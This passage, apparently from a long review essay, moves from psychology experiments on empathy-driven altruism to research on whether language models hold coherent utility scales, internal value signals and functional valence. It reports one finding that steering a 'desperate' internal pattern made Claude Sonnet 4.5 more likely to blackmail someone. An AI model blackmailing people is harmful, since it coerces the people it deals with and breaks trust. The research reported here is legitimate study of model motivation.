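The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes in detail the best-known experiment, from 1981. Each participant, a student, watched what was presented as a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, working on a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. (Elaine was acting, and the broadcast was a recording.) After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. An assistant wondered whether the participant might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the participant if she would.

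To vary empathy, the researchers showed each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers closely matched the participant's own in half the cases and were very different in the other half. To vary the ease of escape, they told some participants that they could leave if they refused to help, and told the others that if they refused, they would have to watch Elaine go through eight more trials. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

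| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Hard escape | 64% | 82% |

If people help only to end their own distress at seeing Elaine in pain, they should leave when escape is easy, since leaving ends that distress as well as helping does, without any shocks. The low-empathy participants fit this prediction, as their rate of helping fell from 64% to 18% when they could leave. The high-empathy participants' rate should also have fallen if they had the same motive, but it didn't. Nearly all of them stayed, although leaving would have spared them the sight of Elaine's pain without ending it.

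Each group had only eleven people, so 82% and 91% differ by a single participant. The gap between 18% and 91% is two people against ten, which is very unlikely to be chance. The team ran six experiments of this kind, with two situations of need and two ways of making escape easy, and usually found the same pattern.

The researchers created this exception deliberately, by telling participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even people who felt a good deal of empathy then helped less when they could leave. This result fits the altruistic hypothesis, because a real concern for Elaine can still be weaker than the wish to avoid pain. But it is poor evidence for that hypothesis, since an egoist would have predicted it too.

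A better objection is that leaving the room may not end the distress. If you walked away from your mother when she was in serious trouble, you would keep thinking about her. Participants who felt close to Elaine may have expected the same, so helping was their only way to feel better. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people expected it to be to stop thinking about the person in need. People who felt more empathy still helped more when they expected it to be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, at least in situations like these, altruism explains the results better than the wish to relieve one's own distress.

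### Avoiding blame and guilt

Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested whether people help those they feel for because they have learned that others will think especially badly of them if they do nothing. They gave students notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student far from home. They asked some to read the notes objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt. Later the students had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would both find out if they refused. For the rest, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms made it look as if nobody would know. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively, even when a refusal would have stayed secret.

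Guilt is harder to test because people can't hide a refusal from themselves. Batson's team instead gave participants good excuses for not helping, assuming that people expect to feel less guilt when they have a good excuse. Batson and Shaw report three such studies.

In one experiment, a pledge form showed either that five of the last seven students had agreed to help a young woman or that only two had. Low-empathy participants helped less when most others had refused, but high-empathy participants did not. In another, participants could work on a task that earned them raffle tickets or on one that spared somebody shocks. Some heard that one task used numbers and the other letters, and that most people preferred the one that earned raffle tickets. They could choose that task and tell themselves they just liked that kind of work. High-empathy participants again didn't use the excuse.

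The third study is the most convincing. Volunteers could take another person's shocks only if they first passed a test, and some heard that most students failed it. Someone who wants only a clear conscience can volunteer and then not try very hard. Low-empathy participants did worse when they thought the test was hard to pass, while high-empathy participants did better. If the high-empathy participants had only wanted to avoid blaming themselves, they would have had no reason to make that extra effort.

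These experiments don't rule out one version of the punishment theory. Many people believe that God sees what they do and punishes those who refuse to help. Neither a sealed envelope nor a deliberately failed test would hide a refusal from such a God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if believers expect this punishment mainly when they feel empathy, they will behave exactly as altruists would. Nobody has systematically tested this, but a natural way to start would be to compare believers with people who have no such beliefs.

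### The reward of helping

People might also help because they look forward to praise or pride, which only the person who helps receives. In one study, participants expected to be able to save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that they wouldn't get the chance, and some learned that the shocks had been cancelled anyway. If high-empathy participants had wanted to feel proud, those who lost their chance to help should have been disappointed. But their mood improved as much when the shocks were cancelled by luck as when they helped.

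Batson's team also tried to find out what people were thinking about as they decided. People are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word relates to something on their minds. Participants named ink colours while deciding whether to help a young woman who had lost her parents and was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister. Among those with high empathy, the ones who helped tended to be slower on words such as "loss" and "adopt", but not on "proud" and "praise" or on "guilt" and "shame".

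These results don't rule out a subtler reward, the pleasure of seeing the other person's relief. Smith, Keating and Stotland suggested in 1989 that empathic people help to share in this joy. Their theory fits the mood study, because the joy is the same whoever brings about the relief. If they are right, empathy should increase helping only when people expect to hear how things turned out. Their experiment at first showed that empathy increased helping with or without such news. However, a check suggested that their attempt to vary empathy had failed, so they regrouped participants by how much empathy and distress they reported. After that, empathy mattered only when participants expected news. Batson and Shaw distrust this measure and have little confidence in the experiment as a whole.

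Batson and five colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In two of them, participants heard an interview with a person in need, then chose between hearing a second interview with the same person and hearing one with somebody else. Before choosing, they learned that the person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by the second interview. Someone seeking shared joy should be more eager to listen when good news is likely. High-empathy participants were more interested than low-empathy ones, but their interest didn't rise steadily with the chance of good news. Their responses fit concern for the person better than a desire to share in good news.

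### Relieving sadness

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed in 1987 that feeling for someone in trouble makes us sad, and that we help because helping cheers us up. If so, anything else that cheered us up would serve the same purpose. In one experiment, participants took a placebo that supposedly kept their mood from changing for a while, so they had no reason to expect that helping would improve it. Those with high empathy were then not especially helpful, as the theory predicts.

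Batson and Shaw reply that the procedures in these experiments may have distracted people from the person in need. They prefer to tell some participants that they will have a mood-lifting experience whether or not they help. When Mark Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988, the amount of help people offered tended to fit the sadness theory, but not reliably, and the proportion who helped fitted altruism at least as well. Batson's team ran two similar studies, and in both, high-empathy participants went on helping even though they expected to be cheered up anyway.

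Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness theory is probably wrong, but add that they may be mistaken. Their verdict deserves somewhat less weight because they are a party to the dispute. But Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), grant that the altruistic account had prevailed "in important respects", even if some researchers doubted that it had prevailed on every point.

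### Feeling at one with the other person

The same paper criticizes the whole strategy of Batson's team, which eliminated egoistic motives one at a time, often in different situations. If one experiment shows that guilt doesn't explain helping and another shows that sadness doesn't, sadness could still explain the helping in the first and guilt in the second. This is a fair logical point, but if several selfish motives contributed together, removing one should usually reduce helping at least somewhat. The experiments mostly found no such reduction among high-empathy participants, though with groups this small they could easily have missed a modest one.

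Cialdini and colleagues then offered a rival explanation, *oneness*, that might cover all the cases. On this account, when we take someone's perspective or are close to them, we see more of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. In their first study, 90 students each thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from none to letting the person move in rent-free, and rated their empathy, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe it.

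Empathy predicted helping even after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness, but its contribution almost disappeared when they also controlled for oneness. Oneness alone accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and empathy alone for less than 0.5%. The pattern was the same when the person had died and left two children without a home, and when the person only needed to find a phone.

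The participants only imagined giving this help, and the analysis compares their ratings without changing how much oneness they feel. Batson's group also found problems in the method, and in two experiments they designed to avoid those problems, empathy clearly did affect helping.

The argument also requires people to believe that they are the same person as someone else, and it is doubtful that overlapping circles measure this. If Sophia saves money at 30 to live comfortably at 70, her motive is selfish because the 70-year-old will be her. But two friends can be very close, and very alike, without either believing that they are one person. May (2011) remarks in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging* that someone who really believed that they existed in two separate bodies would seem delusional. Cialdini and colleagues say that people's ideas of themselves overlap, not that anyone confuses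 the two bodies, and for this reason they call the motive "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic.

The outcome of this argument has little bearing on whether psychological hedonism is true. Someone who takes in an evicted friend because "we" are in trouble may not be selfless, but that doesn't mean they are seeking a pleasant feeling.

### What remains open

Most of these experiments were small, and many findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so it is reasonable to ask whether the basic effect is real. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) tested it on 680 people online, with a preregistered analysis plan, and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. But egoists also accept that link, so the evidence about motives still comes mainly from the smaller experiments.

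The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Batson's case as strong but not conclusive. Batson argues by elimination, so every explanation he hasn't considered weakens his conclusion. Besides wanting to avoid divine punishment, people might help because they ultimately want to uphold a principle such as fairness, or to comply with the customs of their society. Some helping may not come from any ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) suggest that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping was rewarded in the past, and that they can keep helping after the rewards stop.

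Studies of young children have similar gaps. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Rewarding them for helping may make them less willing to help later. But adults may have already rewarded these children for helping before the studies, which don't control for selfish motives as carefully as Batson's do.

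Most of these gaps are a problem for the claim that people are altruistic, but here we need only the weaker claim that people don't seek only their own satisfaction. An ultimate desire for fairness would refute egoism just as an ultimate desire for Elaine's welfare would. A habit that outlasts its rewards would also be a counterexample to the idea that people do everything for satisfaction. Only the remaining egoistic explanations, such as fear of God or a revised theory of sadness, would help the hedonist.

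### Wanting without liking

A hedonist thinks people and animals want things because they expect to enjoy them. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist, has found that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. He and his colleagues measure liking in rats by watching the rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop looking for food, and will starve if nobody feeds them. Yet when sugar water reaches their tongues, they lick their lips as much as ever. Mice with unusually high dopamine go after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but show no more signs of enjoying it. So dopamine changes how hard an animal will work for something without changing how much the animal seems to like it. Liking depends more on other chemical systems,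 including the brain's own opioids.

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that a rat can even want something it has only ever disliked. Shortly after a lever appeared, the researchers squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into each rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made their bodies severely short of salt, which they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt again. They had never enjoyed the salt, so a memory of enjoying it could not have drawn them to the lever.

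A hedonist could still reply that the shortage made the rats expect to enjoy salt for the first time. We also can't be sure that lip-licking reveals a conscious feeling, or that a rat's sudden attraction to a lever is the same kind of thing as a person's considered desire.

The evidence from humans is less clear. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more and more L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, even though they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't. But Garson, citing Berridge himself, cautions that there seems to be no well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something while believing it will bring no pleasure. The separate brain systems make such a case possible in theory, and Garson thinks one would have to be found to decisively refute traditional hedonism.

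### Pleasure as a teacher

Dickinson's rat gave up sugar water only after tasting it again. Its earlier sickness had primed its body to react to sugar water with immediate nausea, but the rat couldn't know this until it drank. This suggests that pleasure, if it isn't what animals seek, may be a way for them to learn how their bodies react to food and drink.

Dickinson explains this by dividing the mind into two parts. One consists of reflexes and learned associations, which stay closely tied to the body's needs. The other represents goals and ways of reaching them. It is more flexible, but it can adopt goals that harm the animal. Pleasure and discomfort connect the two. When the animal reaches a goal, how it feels raises or lowers the value it places on that goal, and its later choices depend on the new value. The rat had to taste the sugar water again because nothing had changed its stored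 value until then.

On this account, pleasure or nausea determines whether the rat will keep pursuing sugar water. This is close to Byrnes's description of an agent that chooses by learned values, which reward corrects only after the agent acts. The experiment can't prove the account, because a hedonist can explain the result too, as Garson concedes.

Some arguments assume, by analogy with people, that an agent that learns from reward must be seeking some inner satisfaction. The evidence gives little support for that assumption even about people. The most popular theories that people help others in order to feel better themselves have done badly in experiments, and pleasure may influence which desires last without being what people desire. None of this establishes what a trained AI wants, which depends on its own training and has to be tested directly.

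The experiments also don't settle whether people weigh all their desires on a single scale. Batson's participants took mild shocks in Elaine's place but were less willing to take painful ones. They may have compared her suffering and their own on one scale, or they may have acted on the stronger of two separate drives.

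## Whether one scale of value explains language models' choices

Testing whether a person weighs everything on one scale is hard, because people get bored and remember their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a language model to compare the same two things as many times as they like, in separate conversations that share no memory. They can also look inside its network for something that works like a scale.

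Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices are orderly enough, some utility function describes them. Researchers need to test whether a language model's choices are that orderly, and whether the utility function that describes them also helps to produce them.

### Fitting a scale to paired choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". An answer can depend on which option comes first, so they asked each question in both orders and pooled the results. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they asked mainly about the pairs they expected to be most informative.

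They then looked for a scale that would reproduce the answers. Their method treats the model as if it drew a utility for each event from a bell curve every time it was asked, and picked the event with the higher draw. Each event has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing event 1 over event 2 is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the standard bell curve, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes about 84%. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and property rights for AIs an average of 0. If σ² is 0.5 for both, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If σ² is 2 for both, the figure drops to 69%.

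The researchers fit averages and spreads to most of the answers, then test how well these predict the answers they held back. If a model's choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or changed at random, no set of numbers would predict the held-back answers well.

The fit improved steadily with the models' general ability. More capable models were more decisive, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the value it gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the values it gave to particular candidates winning.

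A scale of value also implies exchange rates between the things it ranks. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many hypothetical choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for the scale inside the network with *linear probes*. A probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, with weights that researchers train to predict something. These probes were trained to predict an event's average utility and spread from the activity that its description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the scale fitted directly to the answers.

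In the last test, the researchers asked open questions instead of offering a choice between "A" and "B". For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a certain museum, then checked whether the model named the option with the highest utility on its own scale. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. That is a strong tendency when there are many paintings to choose from, but a single-quantity maximizer would name the top option every time, apart from errors in measuring the scale.

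### Preferred outcomes and effort

The models' answers to these questions had no consequences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it says it prefers. They first fitted scales to the choices of seven models in four domains. The options in three domains were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The options in the fourth were government policies. The scales predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

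The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which saw neither the promise nor the ranking, judged which piece was better.

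Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that differed in other ways, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The table leaves out ties.

| Versions compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
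| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance overall, and was no better than chance for any model on any task. But the plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

When both versions of a prompt promised money for a children's hospital, the models still wrote better if the prompt urged them to. This is evidence against the possible reply that a maximizer with nothing to lose by trying would do its best for any outcome it likes at all, and so would write equally well for any two such outcomes. Such a maximizer would already be doing its best for the hospital, so a plea for effort should have made no difference.

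The models may also have doubted that any sponsor would pay. They wrote worse when the cause was harmful, which suggests that they didn't ignore consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training could lower the quality of the work even if the models weren't weighing outcomes.

A scale of value might also predict behaviour other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice about donations is much like answering a question about which outcome is better. A scale that predicts both the advice and the answers may describe how a model responds to such questions without being something the model works to increase.

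### When choices go in circles

A scale can predict most choices and still fail in a regular way on the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for regular failures using a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes random slips, A must be at least as far above C as B is, so the model should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, when the first two probabilities are at least one half,

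P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

If the model chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would violate the condition, although it would still usually choose A. If it chose A over C only 30% of the time, its choices would form a circle.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, to compare 50 items of each of four kinds. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For nearly every combination of model and task, the answers were too inconsistent to be explained by one ranking with random errors. Pooled answers could look circular if each wording produced its own ranking, so the researchers repeated the test with the wording and the order of the options fixed. This time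 they rejected a single ranking for every combination.

The test assumes that slips follow the same pattern for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each event have its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the model's valuation of C varies widely (σ = 3) while its valuations of A and B hardly vary (σ = 0.3). The bell-curve formula then gives a 99% chance of choosing A over B, 63% for B over C and 75% for A over C. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from one scale.

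Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are stronger evidence against a single scale. On Mazeika and colleagues' scale, a model chooses the event with the higher average value more than half the time, whatever the spreads, so these preferences can't form a circle. Chawla and colleagues report a circle in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues rarely found circles in the largest models, so part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models and the choice of questions.

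### Mixtures of rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. The company board whose majority votes went in a circle shows how this could work. If a model used Alice's, Bob's and Carol's rankings a third of the time each, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two times in three.

In their statistical model, each answer begins with a random choice of one ranking, or *component*. The answer then depends on that component's scores for the two items, or sometimes on a coin flip. The researchers' count of components depends on how often each is used. Two components used equally count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as only about 1.4. The researchers allowed at most five components.

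| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |

Component counts close to five are uncertain because, on artificial data, the method worked well for up to four components and less well for five. On most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

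A model can come close to having a single moral ranking. One component is enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B in moral dilemmas, where it protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Answers from a large group of people required about 2.6 components, and the most common one, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's ranking. But even Gemma's choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and its rankings of jokes required about three components.

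The columns on cities and half-lives show why we shouldn't read every component as a set of values. Denver's population is a matter of fact, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components and forty-first in its main one. The model seems to make consistent errors about Denver. Models might also consistently misjudge what the descriptions in some moral dilemmas imply. Chawla and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish a mixture from errors that affect several comparisons together. Their results are good evidence that one noisy ranking doesn't fully describe these models, but much weaker evidence that the models have several sets of values.

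### Moral principles and the effect of averaging

A stricter test gave less support to mixtures. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two short stories described something morally worse. Each story broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. There were six sets of stories, from the most to the least severe, each presented in two orders, which gave twelve sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer before it wrote anything, instead of collecting repeated answers.

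| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed loosely | The higher-ranked violation gets at least 50% in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed firmly | The higher-ranked violation gets at least 90% in every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities are a weighted average over consistent rankings | 13 |

A set of choice probabilities can meet the loose standard and still fit no mixture of rankings. If a model always judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, then every ranking in the mixture must place X as worse than Z, and the model should always judge it that way too. If it does so only half the time, no mixture explains its choices. Conversely, suppose a model judges X worse than Y 60% of the time, Y worse than Z 60% of the time, and X worse than Z 40% of the time. Its majority judgments then form a circle, which a mixture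 can produce but a single ranking cannot.

Wasson et al. and Chawla et al. can both be right, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking does without matching them exactly, and the two teams used different models and questions. But the low count for mixtures is a reason not to assume that several coherent rankings explain whatever a single one can't.

Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm to people as the worst violation, but ranked it second from the bottom when the order within each pair was reversed.

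Averaging each model's twelve sets of choices removed most of this disorder. Four of the five models then fitted a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve sets used to produce it.

This affects how we should read *Utility Engineering*, which also pools answers from both orderings of the options. Pooling is a sensible way to cancel a model's tendency to pick whichever option comes first. But the resulting scale describes an average, which may not match the single answer a person gets when asking the model for a decision with one wording.

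All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method needs the probabilities of an immediate answer. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models that reason before answering would be more consistent.

### Choices about money

Models choose more consistently when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by two numbers, an expected return and a measure of risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and every model's choices were risk-averse, some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have a risk attitude chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched the target.

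Even in choices between investments, irrelevant details changed how strongly a model preferred one option to another. Its preference could shift when an option moved to a different place in the list, or when the list gained a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so the model's choice changed only when two options were nearly tied.

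Strength of preference matters because a maximizer of expected utility weighs risks by how much better one outcome is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models estimate strength of preference consistently in dollars. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Someone who would pay up to $300 for one flight and $200 for another should be indifferent between them when the first costs $100 more. The models' answers about maximum prices and about indifference persistently disagreed, and no single utility function reproduced both. Because the questions were about someone else's tastes, the study measured how consistently models estimate these amounts, not what the models themselves value.

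### Neurons that predict success

A model might contain a scale of value even if its answers to questionnaires are inconsistent. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in models that solve mathematical and scientific problems. They trained a probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons as with all of them. They call this small subset *value neurons*.

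The probe's predictions were modestly accurate. Given one problem the model would solve and one it would fail, the probe scored the solvable problem higher about 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% when using question length alone.

They also found what they call *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. If 30% of a model's attempts succeed when it continues from one point in its solution, and 80% succeed when it continues from one paragraph later, that paragraph has a *prediction error* of +0.5. These neurons became more active when the model found a crucial step and less active when it made a mistake.

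Silencing 1% of the neurons in one layer at a time, chosen for their value predictions, cut one model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 20.3% on average across the four layers tested. Silencing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Silencing the chosen neurons barely changed recall of facts in the one layer where the researchers tested it. They call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that carry unusually large signals, and losing those could damage reasoning for causes unrelated to value.

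Even if the evidence holds up, "reward" here means that the answer is correct. A signal that predicts success can help a solver notice that an approach is failing, whatever the solver wants. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues' program used the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next steps, which raised average accuracy from 66.1% with random choice to 72.3%. The signal therefore contains useful information about which steps are good, but because the program did the choosing, the experiment doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal to choose.

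### Why a decodable scale need not be an aim

Ren and colleagues (2026) searched for a scale closer to felt satisfaction, which they call "experienced utility". They gave models transcripts of two conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it happier or less sad. The scale they fitted to the answers predicted 84.6% of choices, and linear probes of twelve models' internal activity predicted 82.9%. Ren and colleagues took this to mean that experienced utility is more than a feature of the text a model produces. The philosopher Iwan Williams examines their study in *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026).

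The probes show that the network contains information about which conversation the model will pick, but they don't show that the model picks conversations in order to get a high score. Similarly, a probe could read the outside temperature from the delivery robot's network because the robot has learned that its battery drains faster in the cold, even though the robot isn't trying to make the weather warmer.

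A language model could have an internal scale of preference without aiming to maximize it. Later parts of the network might not use the scale at all, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The model might use it only as knowledge, for example to predict what people approve of or what a cheerful assistant would say. It might be only one of several influences on the model's choices. Even if the scale decided every choice, the model might be aiming at the outcomes that rank high on it rather than at raising the internal number itself.

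Williams borrows a distinction between scales that reflect preferences and scales that generate them. Fitting numbers to choices can show only that a scale reflects preferences. To show that it generates them, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether the choices change too.

Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a language model's internal activity that tracked how much the model preferred each of several tasks. Strengthening the activity along that direction, a form of *steering*, could make Google's Gemma 3 27B choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect on a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B. The direction can therefore influence choices, but it is at most part of what normally produces them.

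Another difficulty is that a probe may respond to particular words. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a game in which it picked a number from 1 to 3 and earned that many points. Some prompts said that picking 3 would cause the model pain, and others said that picking 2 would give it pleasure. Probes perfectly separated the two kinds of prompt from the first layers of the network onward. A simple count of the words in the prompt also separated them well, so much of the probes' success requires no understanding of pain. Steering in later layers shifted the model's choice between 2 and 3, which is better evidence that the network uses a signal of this kind.

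### Functional valence

Some researchers describe such signals as pleasure and pain, or at least as states with the same function. A state has *functional valence* if it plays the same role in thought and behaviour as pleasant and unpleasant states do in people and animals, whether or not anyone experiences it. An unpleasant state moves people to stop whatever is causing it, and can also move them to change the state directly, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. The state is the person's own, and it biases their attention, memory and judgment.

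Williams argues that nobody has shown that language models have states that do all this. Ren and colleagues came closest when they gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations that scored low on experienced utility, though the link was much weaker in some models. Williams points out that a model might have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could make it both end a conversation and report that the conversation had made it sad. Ren and colleagues also didn't steer the signal to test whether it caused the model to end the conversation.

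Anthropic researchers, led by Sofroniew, found internal patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was. The patterns influenced the model's behavior. Strengthening "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone, but strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend simply on pleasantness. The model also used the same patterns for its own replies, for the user and for fictional characters, which suggests that they may work more like beliefs about how somebody feels than like the model's own feelings.

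Williams considers it an open question whether language models have functional valence. The evidence doesn't rule it out, and several of the missing experiments would be fairly easy to run.

### Choosing by hidden valence

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested seven open-weight models without asking them how they feel. They calculated a valence pattern for each model by comparing the network's activity on passages about states such as contentment and relief with its activity on passages about states such as distress and dread. Each model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and described each several times. The researchers added or subtracted the pattern from the network's activity during visits to one zone only. They then stopped altering the activity and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

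Models tended to choose a zone after positive steering and avoid it after negative steering. This alone is weak evidence, because steering also made the descriptions more cheerful or more gloomy, and the models could read them when choosing. So Berg and Kaiser had the models write all the descriptions without steering. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each word in a *cache*, which it uses to produce later words. They applied steering only while the model rebuilt this cache from the fixed text, so the text was the same in all conditions and only the stored results differed.

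The hidden difference still shifted the choices of five of the seven models, and stronger steering generally had a larger effect. When the researchers asked which zone the model would prefer to avoid, the effect reversed, as it should if the steering had made one zone seem better. Random patterns of the same strength had a much smaller effect.

This is better evidence than a probe can provide that a scale of value generates the model's choices. But the value seems to belong to the zone rather than to the model's own state. When the text said that a woman, Maya, had visited the zones, steering her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits had. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone. An agent that cared only about its own satisfaction would have less reason to base its choice on Maya's.

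Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo 2 32B. The effect was almost absent when the model had only learned to predict text, and it grew mainly during a later stage, when the model learned to favour the better of two answers. The valence pattern had hardly changed by then. The training seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad states to the model's choices.

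The researchers then let OLMo steer itself, which bears directly on whether it aims at a high reading on this scale. They applied an unexplained "adjustment" to the model's internals and gave it two tools, one to apply the adjustment and one to clear it. When it could clear the steering, it did so about 35% of the time for strong negative steering, 21% for weaker negative steering, 7% for random patterns, and 4–5% for positive steering. But it rarely chose positive steering. After it received the strongest positive steering, it applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had not been steered beforehand, a difference that could easily be chance.

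A model whose main goal was to raise its own valence, and that understood what the tool did, would have used it nearly every time. OLMo may not have understood, since it could learn this only by trying the tool. Its removal of negative steering is also hard to interpret, because the steering was active while it decided. A pattern that makes a model write about distress might also make it more likely to call a tool named "reset", even if it isn't trying to feel better.

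## Competing drives inside trained networks

A language model may have several motives that training strengthened on different occasions, and its choices may depend on which of them the situation activates rather than on what would raise an internal score. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an account of this kind, *shard theory*, in 2022. It tries to explain what trained agents aim at, given Turner's earlier argument that they mostly don't aim at reward.

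### How shards form

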